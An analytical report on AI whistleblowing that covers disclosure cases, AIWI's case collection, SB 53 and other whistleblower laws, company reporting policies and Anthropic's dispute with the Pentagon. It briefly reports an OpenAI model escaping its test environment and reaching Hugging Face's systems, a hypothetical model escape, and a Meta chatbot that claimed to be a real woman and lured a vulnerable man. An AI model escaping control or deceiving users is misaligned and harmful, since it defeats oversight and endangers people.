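In 2021, Frances Haugen disclosed Facebook's own research. Facebook could tell outside critics that they did not understand its systems, but it could not easily say that about research it had done itself. AIWI says Haugen's testimony directly shaped the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. Both laws were already in draft when she came forward, so she may have strengthened them but did not start them.

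Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, warned in 2024 that Copilot Designer, the company's AI image generator, was producing violent and sexualised pictures. He complained internally, then went to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, and to the Senate. According to Longterm Wiki, he also alleged that Microsoft's lawyers had blocked his attempts to alert the public. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features. AIWI lists Jones as still working at Microsoft in March 2026.

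Anyone with access to Copilot Designer could check Jones's warning by typing in a request and looking at the result. He could therefore use his own name without relying on confidential documents or asking people to take his word. That may have helped him keep his job, though one case is weak evidence.

### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while people testing the new o3 model had only days. In AIWI's summary, testers said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the earlier, longer testing period.

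One of the sources' two other complaints concerned fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. A model that is bad at planning a biological attack might get better at it after such training, so OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested only fine-tuned versions of older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

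The other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved before training is complete. A former member of its technical staff told the newspaper that it was "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated".

OpenAI disputed the criticism, according to an article copied on Goldbach's blog (2025). It said that there was no agreed recipe for tasks like fine-tuning, that its methods were the best it could manage and that its reports described them openly. It also said that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it released and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

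An independent account supports the claim about time. METR, an outside organisation that tests models for OpenAI, said it had "relatively little time" with o3, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. It had spent longer testing o1, an earlier model. Automation may explain some of the reduction in testing time at OpenAI. Computers can repeat known tests quickly, but they are less likely to replace months of people looking for failures that nobody has thought of.

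It is less clear whether OpenAI broke a promise. It had committed to testing models before release but had not said for how long, so a few days might have been enough to comply. OpenAI has also described giving early checkpoints to outside testers, so their use was not a secret. The complaint about fine-tuning was stronger because readers could check one of OpenAI's commitments against its published safety reports.

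The Financial Times article did not visibly change OpenAI's testing. The company revised its safety framework within days, and a spokesperson pointed to the new version when Obsolete asked about the article, but the revision probably took longer than a few days to prepare. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the new framework no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, a change the article's sources had not asked for.

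The eight sources reduced the trade-off between evidence and numbers. They mostly described how OpenAI ran its tests rather than what the tests found, so they disclosed nothing that would help someone misuse a model. Far more people, including some outside the company, know a testing deadline than know a particular result. The journalist also acted much like the organiser of a confidential petition, combining several people's accounts while keeping their names secret.

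### Meta's rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. Outsiders had no more access to these rules than to companies' safety test results. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to give false medical information and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

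Meta confirmed the document was authentic. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples involving children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He acknowledged the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had raised, and it declined to share the new version.

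Other journalists had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. The document showed that Meta's own rules permitted these conversations, which made a fault or users tricking the software a much less believable explanation. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that confidential documents like this are some of the best descriptions of how such systems are likely to behave.

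A second article by Horwitz, reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describes the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man whose mind had declined after a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" told him it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death. His family had the messages, but only the document could show that Meta's rules did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings.

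Horwitz wrote only that Reuters had seen the document, while AIWI attributes the disclosure to an anonymous Meta employee. Staff and contractors used the rules to build and train the chatbots, so there were probably many possible sources, which made the document safer to leak than a test result that only a few people had seen.

Meta deleted the passages about children before the article appeared, whereas OpenAI defended its testing. This is most likely because reasonable people can disagree about how long a safety test should take, but almost nobody would defend letting chatbots flirt with children. Meta also gave up little by deleting the passages. According to AIWI, 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, the Senate opened an investigation and the FTC began an inquiry. Meta later overhauled its policy on chatbots for teenagers.

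### OpenAI's reported tool for tracing leaks

In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT to investigate leaks. According to AIWI, investigators gave the tool a news article, and it compared the text with the company's internal documents, emails and Slack chat messages to work out which employees had had access to the leaked information.

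The report relied on one anonymous person familiar with the matter. AIWI includes no reply from OpenAI and says it did not contact any of the companies in its collection.

A tool like this can identify the people who had access to a fact, but not which of them passed it on. In the earlier example, it could reduce eight suspects to two by finding the message that the journalist quoted, but one of the two would still be innocent. An investigator could do the same by hand, but searching thousands of messages takes so long that a company would probably do it only for serious leaks. Software makes the search fast enough to do for every article.

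OpenAI has legitimate reasons to trace leaks, since a rival could profit from its technical secrets. But the same search can find an employee who warned a newspaper about a skipped safety test just as easily as one who sold a secret. Even if the report is inaccurate, it may deter employees from talking if they believe the tool might find them.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice-president in charge of product policy, the team that writes the rules for how people may use the company's products. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a leave of absence. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissal in February.

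Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* summarises the Journal's report. Beiermeister had told colleagues that she opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT hold sexually explicit conversations. She also thought OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation material were too weak, and that the company could not keep adult content away from teenagers well enough.

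OpenAI said it had dismissed Beiermeister for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and denied any connection with the concerns she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Thubron reports in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* that OpenAI also said she had made valuable contributions. Members of the company's advisory council on well-being and AI had asked it to reconsider the adult mode, he notes, so she was not alone in her objections.

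Sayidali and colleagues point out that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections, and say that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. The timing is suspicious but not conclusive, since a company can have a genuine complaint against someone who has also annoyed its managers. It would help to know whether the colleague complained before or after she raised her concerns, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of the same thing, but neither is public.

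Anyone could debate her objection to the adult mode, which Sam Altman had announced publicly in October 2025. Her other objection concerned how well OpenAI's safeguards protected children, which only people with access to those safeguards could assess. The dispute over her dismissal did not resolve that question.

A similar dispute followed in October 2026. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three dismissed employees said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information. Such an accusation is especially hard for outsiders to assess, because safety staff routinely handle sensitive information and often cannot explain a concern without it.

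### What the collected cases can show

To find out what usually happens to people who speak up, AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22 of them in March 2026, 6 with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. The named cases are those of Haugen, Jones, Jack Poulson, Timnit Gebru, Daniel Kokotajlo (together with the other right-to-warn signatories) and Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla.

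Most of the named whistleblowers first raised their concerns internally. All six cases attracted public support, such as open letters or sympathetic press coverage. The whistleblowers' outcomes varied widely. Three founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but was still out of work when AIWI published his story.

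In the anonymous cases, which date from March 2025 to February 2026, insiders mostly went to the press. AIWI sees several patterns in their disclosures, including cuts to safety teams, failures to protect children and military contracts that went ahead before any visible internal review. Its summary attributes six of the cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list shows seven for OpenAI and six for xAI.

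AIWI concludes that anonymous disclosure has become far more common, because it documented more anonymous cases from one year than named cases from nearly a decade. That may be right, but AIWI chose which cases to publish, and the two groups are not quite alike. Some anonymous entries are leaks about business problems, such as slow progress on OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Another concerns legal demands that OpenAI sent to its critics, several of whom spoke under their own names.

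AIWI claims that every named case led to some change at the company. There are three reasons an insider should not read this as a 100 percent success rate.

First, people tend to hear about the warnings that worked. Suppose 100 insiders raise a serious concern and 10 of them get a change. If only those 10 become well known, the success rate among well-known cases will be 100 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. Beri and Baker (2026) acknowledge this problem in their research for *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They randomly sampled 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers in many industries, and every one had succeeded. They would have liked to include people who reported without effect and people who kept quiet, but those cases rarely become public.

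AIWI also counts public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact on the company. A case has to attract some scrutiny to become famous, so almost any famous whistleblower will count as having had an impact. Jones got changes to a product, while AIWI's overview credits Kokotajlo's group with influencing policy but lists no effect on the company beyond scrutiny. Product changes and scrutiny count equally towards the 100 percent.

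Finally, it is hard to tell what effect a resignation or disclosure had. Google cancelled its Chinese search engine after Poulson resigned, but human rights groups, politicians and its own privacy staff had also objected. The anonymous cases have the same problem. AIWI lists a French police raid on xAI's offices among the results of a Washington Post article published only days earlier, but AIWI also says that disclosures in September 2025 had already prompted a criminal investigation in France.

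Collections of famous cases can also make retaliation look more common than it is. Like the older case studies, lists of notable whistleblowers probably leave out people whose managers fixed the problem. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, a range that reflects gaps in the records. Only 13 percent of the sample had reported anonymously, which Beri and Baker think is probably because named people make better news stories.

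Calculating a real success rate would require a count of everyone who raised a concern, including those whose concerns changed nothing. Only the company could supply that count for reports that stay inside the company.

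## 2024 to 2026: whistleblower laws and company reporting policies

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company believes that its newest model could break out of the isolated computers where the company tests it. Her manager disagrees, and as far as she knows the company has broken no law. She could take her concern to a regulator, a member of the company's board, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, or a journalist. Before choosing, she would want to know whether the company could legally fire her for speaking up.

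Federal protections for private-sector workers cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most American states protect only people who report illegal conduct, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may be unprotected. Sayidali and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told a government body.

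An employee can sometimes report a safety danger as securities fraud. If a company has assured investors that its models are securely contained, an employee who knows otherwise could go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). That route has become less promising. According to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise, the SEC paid whistleblowers $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, a steep fall. It has also put less effort into punishing companies that obstruct reports.

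### California's SB 53

California passed SB 53, the first American state law with whistleblower protections written for AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

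SB 53 protects two kinds of report, one of which is a report by any employee of a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. The act forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it penalises large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. If a large developer skips a test it promised in its framework, an employee can report the violation to the state's Attorney General without having to show that the model is dangerous.

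Protection is much narrower for warnings about danger where nobody has broken the law. It covers only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a model escaping control and injuring someone, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to harm. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that a broad reading would include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. A court may have to decide which reading applies.

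The covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, and that this danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk by its size, cause and likelihood:

- The model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
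- It would do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.
- The risk is "foreseeable and material". The law gives no minimum probability.

The engineer's concern meets the second condition, since a model that breaks out of its test environment has evaded its developer's control. The first condition is harder to meet, because she has to explain what the model would do after escaping. A warning that it would cause $200 million of damage to hospital computers would not qualify, even if she were certain, and neither would a warning that exactly 50 people would die. The Institute for Law & AI worries that people who cannot calculate the harm from a new kind of risk will keep quiet, and notes that the law excludes human-directed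 cyberattacks of any size. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it would rarely help an employee who objects to a military contract.

A covered employee may warn the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate. If the company then fires her, she must show that her warning contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. She can ask the court for a temporary order protecting her during the case, and the court must consider whether the company's treatment of her would deter her colleagues from reporting. If she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees.

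The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. The smaller amount would matter little to a large frontier developer, although a successful lawsuit could cost the company more.

The Attorney General also has no clear power to act if nobody has broken the law. In the simple model of reporting described earlier, SB 53 makes retaliation less likely but does little to make a report more likely to stop the danger.

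### The anonymous channel and the late amendments

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations internally. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on what it has found and done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them.

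SB 53's quarterly rule is probably its most useful part, because it makes it harder for a manager to hide a warning. The anonymity protection is weaker, because the law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify who made a report. Employees need only good faith to use the reporting channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. A sincere employee whose evidence turned out to be weak could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her.

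An early draft of the California bill would have opened the channel to any employee who believed in good faith that the company's activities posed a "critical risk". The final version limits it to covered employees reporting violations or catastrophic risks. The State Assembly amended the bill on 5 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's analysis, and Newsom signed it 24 days later. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. SB 1047, a broader AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had also used a wider definition of employee.

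Every employee can report violations of a law that did not exist before, so "illusion" is too strong. But the criticism is fair for warnings about danger, and even more so for contractors, whom SB 53 does not protect even though companies often hire them to look for flaws in models.

SB 53 may eventually provide part of the missing count of warnings that result in no action. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised totals from covered employees' reports each year. These totals will not include warnings raised only within a company.

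### New York's general whistleblower law

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which applies to all industries, has for years protected workers who warn of danger. An employee must reasonably believe that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but does not need to identify a legal violation or predict 50 casualties. According to the Institute for Law & AI, significant harm to even one person can be enough, and the law also protects contractors.

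The engineer would therefore be better off in New York than in California, whether or not she works on safety, but many frontier AI staff work in California. In New York, she would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, unless the danger was serious and imminent. New York has also passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers. Once it is in force, employees there will be able to report violations under Section 740.

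### The European Union

The European Union adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and since August 2026 it has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Member states apply the directive through their own laws. It protects employees, contractors and shareholders. Unlike SB 53, it also protects relatives whom a company might punish in the whistleblower's place. The Institute for Law & AI thinks SB 53's omission of relatives could deter whistleblowers in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

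The directive covers breaches of law, including reasonable suspicions of breaches that are very likely to happen. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, so the engineer could report her company if it never properly examined whether the model could escape. Her position would be weaker if the company had studied the risk carefully and decided to accept it.

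The EU is also the only place discussed here where she might be protected after talking to a journalist. She could go public if she had already reported the problem and nobody had taken appropriate action in time, or if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public was imminent or obvious. The signatories of the 2024 right-to-warn letter wanted something similar from companies.

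In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, launched a secure online tool for reporting concerns. For its first eight months, users could not count on the EU Whistleblower Directive to protect them if they reported only breaches of the AI Act. An engineer working in San Francisco under a Californian contract could also use the tool, but she would struggle to enforce European protection if her employer fired her.

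### The proposed federal act

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five senators from both parties introduced a bill that would protect AI whistleblowers in every state. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem.

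The bill protects reports of three things:

1. A violation of federal law connected with AI.
2. A lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire an advanced AI system.
3. A "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

Courts already know the phrase "substantial and specific danger" because federal employees have had protection for reporting one for decades, but they are not familiar with "failure to appropriately respond". *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) warns that an employer could point to almost any response as appropriate. In the engineer's case, the company might run the tests again for two days, change one setting and declare the problem solved. She would then have to argue about the quality of the response as well as the danger.

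They want Congress to delete the phrase, which would be simpler. Their objection is a little overstated, though, because the bill also protects someone who reasonably but mistakenly believes that the company failed to respond. The engineer might avoid the problem by reporting the escape route as a security lapse, since somebody else may obtain a model that can copy itself to an outside computer. In an earlier assessment, the Institute for Law & AI judged that the bill met almost all of its standards for a good AI whistleblower law.

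An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If she had no final decision after 180 days, she could seek a jury trial in federal court. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. Employers could not make her sign these rights away or force her into private arbitration.

Double back pay is worth less to an employee paid largely in shares if courts count only her salary. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If an engineer received half of that pay in equity and a court counted only her salary, double back pay for a year would be $557,000, the same amount she would have earned by staying. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes equity that an employee has yet to earn. Gitau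 and colleagues want the bill to include this equity and to protect foreign staff whose right to remain in the country depends on their employer.

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. But AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*, a legislative tracker, lists no action after the bill's introduction.

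In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that in late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if a single senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

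The defence bill's future was also uncertain after elections that gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine expected it to "get resolved at the same time" as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a Congress, so Grassley would then have to reintroduce his.

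### The engineer's four choices

The table shows whether each law would protect the engineer from retaliation if she worked where it applied, assuming she acts in good faith and has reasonable evidence.

| Law | Regulator | Board member | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if she is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic | Probably, on the same conditions | No | No |
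| New York, Section 740 | Yes, normally after telling her employer | Probably | No | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach | Yes, through the internal channel and on the same condition | No | Only if earlier reports failed or the danger is imminent or obvious |
| Proposed federal act | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond appropriately | Probably, on the same condition | No | No |
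| Most other US states | No | No | No | No |

The American laws probably protect a report to a board member, but this is not certain because they cover reports to people with authority over the employee or authority to fix the problem. A company could argue that only the board as a group has that authority, not a single director. In California, using the anonymous channel would avoid this argument, since the directors should see her report within three months.

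It is risky everywhere for an employee to take a concern to an outside evaluator, although an evaluator might be the best judge of whether she is right. A government testing body could count as a regulator or federal authority, but a private one would not. She can get some of the same benefit from Third Opinion, an AIWI service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

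Evaluators who discover a danger themselves also risk retaliation. A researcher at an independent testing organisation may see that a company has reported only its best results, but she is not the company's employee. Gitau and colleagues say the federal bill would not protect her if the company retaliated, for example by pressing her employer to take her off the work. They propose covering anyone to whom a company gives access to a private model under a written agreement.

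The engineer would be in a much better position if her company's published framework had promised to check whether models could escape, and the company had released this one without checking. Any employee in California could report that to the Attorney General, whatever her job and however many people were at risk. This is a reason for a worried employee to read her company's framework before trying to estimate casualties.

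### Trade secrets and unmanageable disclosure

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws that contain whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. Their opposition has depended on the bill. Transformer reports that Anthropic openly supported SB 53 and that no individual AI company overtly opposed it, though industry groups did.

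The fear is reasonable, because the engineer can hardly explain how a model might escape without describing how the company contains it. But the American laws protect only reports to officials and people inside the company. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and state officials must strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report to anyone else. Officials can still leak a report, and hackers can still steal one. The objection is stronger against the EU's rule on public disclosure, and against a proposal by Gitau and colleagues to add a similar rule to the federal bill.

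Executives also worry that their companies will become unmanageable. People at a frontier AI company constantly disagree about risk, and a manager who overrules ten objections a month does not want each one to become a potential lawsuit. An employee who expects a bad performance review could report a danger first, so that dismissing her looks like retaliation. The heavy burden of proof on employers makes this tactic more attractive. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy a rule from another Californian law, which presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. That rule would also make the tactic more attractive.

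This burden is real, but a company that kept dated records of poor work before the report should be able to meet it. Even a temporary court order under SB 53 does not stop an employer from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct. None of these laws lets an employee veto a decision, so the company can read her report, disagree and release the model.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

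Most people report internally first, so a company's policy may matter more to an engineer than the law. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. Anthropic published its policy more than a year later, and OpenAI then updated its own in 2026.

OpenAI already offered an anonymous hotline, but Transformer found that the 2024 policy was general and offered few specific guarantees. Reports went through the company's legal team, which would also defend OpenAI if the employee later sued. An in-house lawyer might investigate a report thoroughly and fairly, but her duty is to the company, so an employee would be wise not to treat her as a personal adviser. SB 53 does not clearly solve this, since it requires only a "reasonable" internal process and does not say who must run it.

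Anthropic had a separate arrangement for safety complaints before it published a general reporting policy. In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised staff a way to anonymously report possible violations of the framework to a designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. This lets staff raise safety complaints outside the legal team, but the first person to receive them is still a senior employee.

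OpenAI has said that its policies never barred employees from going to regulators. Anthropic went further in one respect in its 2024 framework, promising not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Such a promise is useful, but it is easier to undo than a law because the company can change its own policy.

When AIWI rated six AI companies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published figures on how many reports it received or what happened to them, but the ratings came before Anthropic released its policy. As of December 2025, OpenAI had not committed to publishing these figures.

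### The campaign for publication

In *AI Companies*, an open call to the industry, AIWI asks companies for two levels of openness about their whistleblowing policies. At Level 1, a company publishes its whole policy, including who is protected, who investigates, how long an investigation takes and how employees can go to the authorities. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and the share of whistleblowers who later left. In AIWI's ratings, only OpenAI had reached Level 1.

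AIWI argues that a reporting policy contains no technical secrets and that other industries already publish theirs. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Publication also lets employees read the rules without anybody knowing. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. Another person said in AIWI's anonymous survey that even asking about the procedures was uncomfortable.

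These accounts come from a few self-selected people, and AIWI gives no figures for how common the problem is. The statistics it wants would be more informative, although AIWI warns that, as with hotlines in other industries, a low number of reports is not necessarily good. The share of whistleblowers who leave within a year would be harder to dismiss, at least at a company with enough reports to make the figure meaningful.

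According to AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, an AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, even though AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the campaign began. Koch would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it, so its employees may not know that it objected to a request to publish their rights.

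## 2026: employees and the Pentagon's terms for using AI

Whistleblower laws give little protection to an employee who objects to a lawful military contract. In 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Employees who disagreed signed open letters, filed a court brief, resigned or joined a union. Unlike the Google staff who opposed Project Maven, they could cite a company whose management had refused those terms.

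### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Thubron in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He said the company had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its AI model, Claude, also ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven.

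The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account of the negotiations. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy.

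The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger the department's systems. The government had normally reserved the label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to give the military wider use of Claude. DW reported that Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. On 26 February 2026 he refused to remove the two limits.

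The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Two laws and two courts

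The Pentagon used two laws to label Anthropic a risk, so the company had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who could disrupt or "manipulate" how it works |
| Latest ruling | 27 August 2026: the label was unlawful | 25 September 2026: the label was lawful, by two votes to one |
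| Position in late November 2026 | The ruling was still in effect | Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's evidence "slim". She found that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

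In Washington, the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Anthropic had admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would use them to block work the department considered authorised. He had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the majority had stretched the meaning of "manipulate" too far.

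Anthropic objects that this reading could cover every government contractor. The objection is serious because every software supplier controls what its product does. The department still has to show a risk to national security, but the judges gave it broad discretion to decide what counts as one.

On 18 November the government asked the full court not to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon has stopped using Claude, and its contractors must certify that they do not use it in their military work. Other federal agencies can still buy it. Anthropic says the security-risk label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's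 security risk branding*.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, it was negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of those two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". The employees said the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the others would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

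More than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter by the evening of 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, verified each signature but let people hide their names. Fortune (2026) counted nearly 900 signatures by 10 March. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand.

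These are small shares of the companies' staff. If about 800 of the 900 came from Google, they were 0.4 percent of the nearly 200,000 people at its parent company, compared with at least 4 percent for the Maven petition. Many of the 200,000 don't work on AI, so the share among those who build Google's models was probably higher.

More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on its Gemini models. The Decoder noted that Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. Workers at Amazon, Microsoft and other companies signed similar letters, according to HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*.

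Sam Altman said publicly that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. According to a source in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), OpenAI planned to enforce these limits by keeping its models in the cloud, which would stop the military from installing them on a drone, and by having researchers with security clearances monitor how the military used them.

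Altman was already negotiating with the Pentagon when he made that statement. OpenAI announced a deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, according to an Atlantic report relayed by the news site Hvylya. Critics said the deal lacked the constraints Anthropic had sought. Nearly 100 OpenAI employees had signed the letter by then. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the controversy.

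On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, asked a court to consider a brief supporting it. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness" (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). Employees rarely go to court to support a competitor, especially one whose lost contracts their own employers might win.

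### The union drive at Google DeepMind

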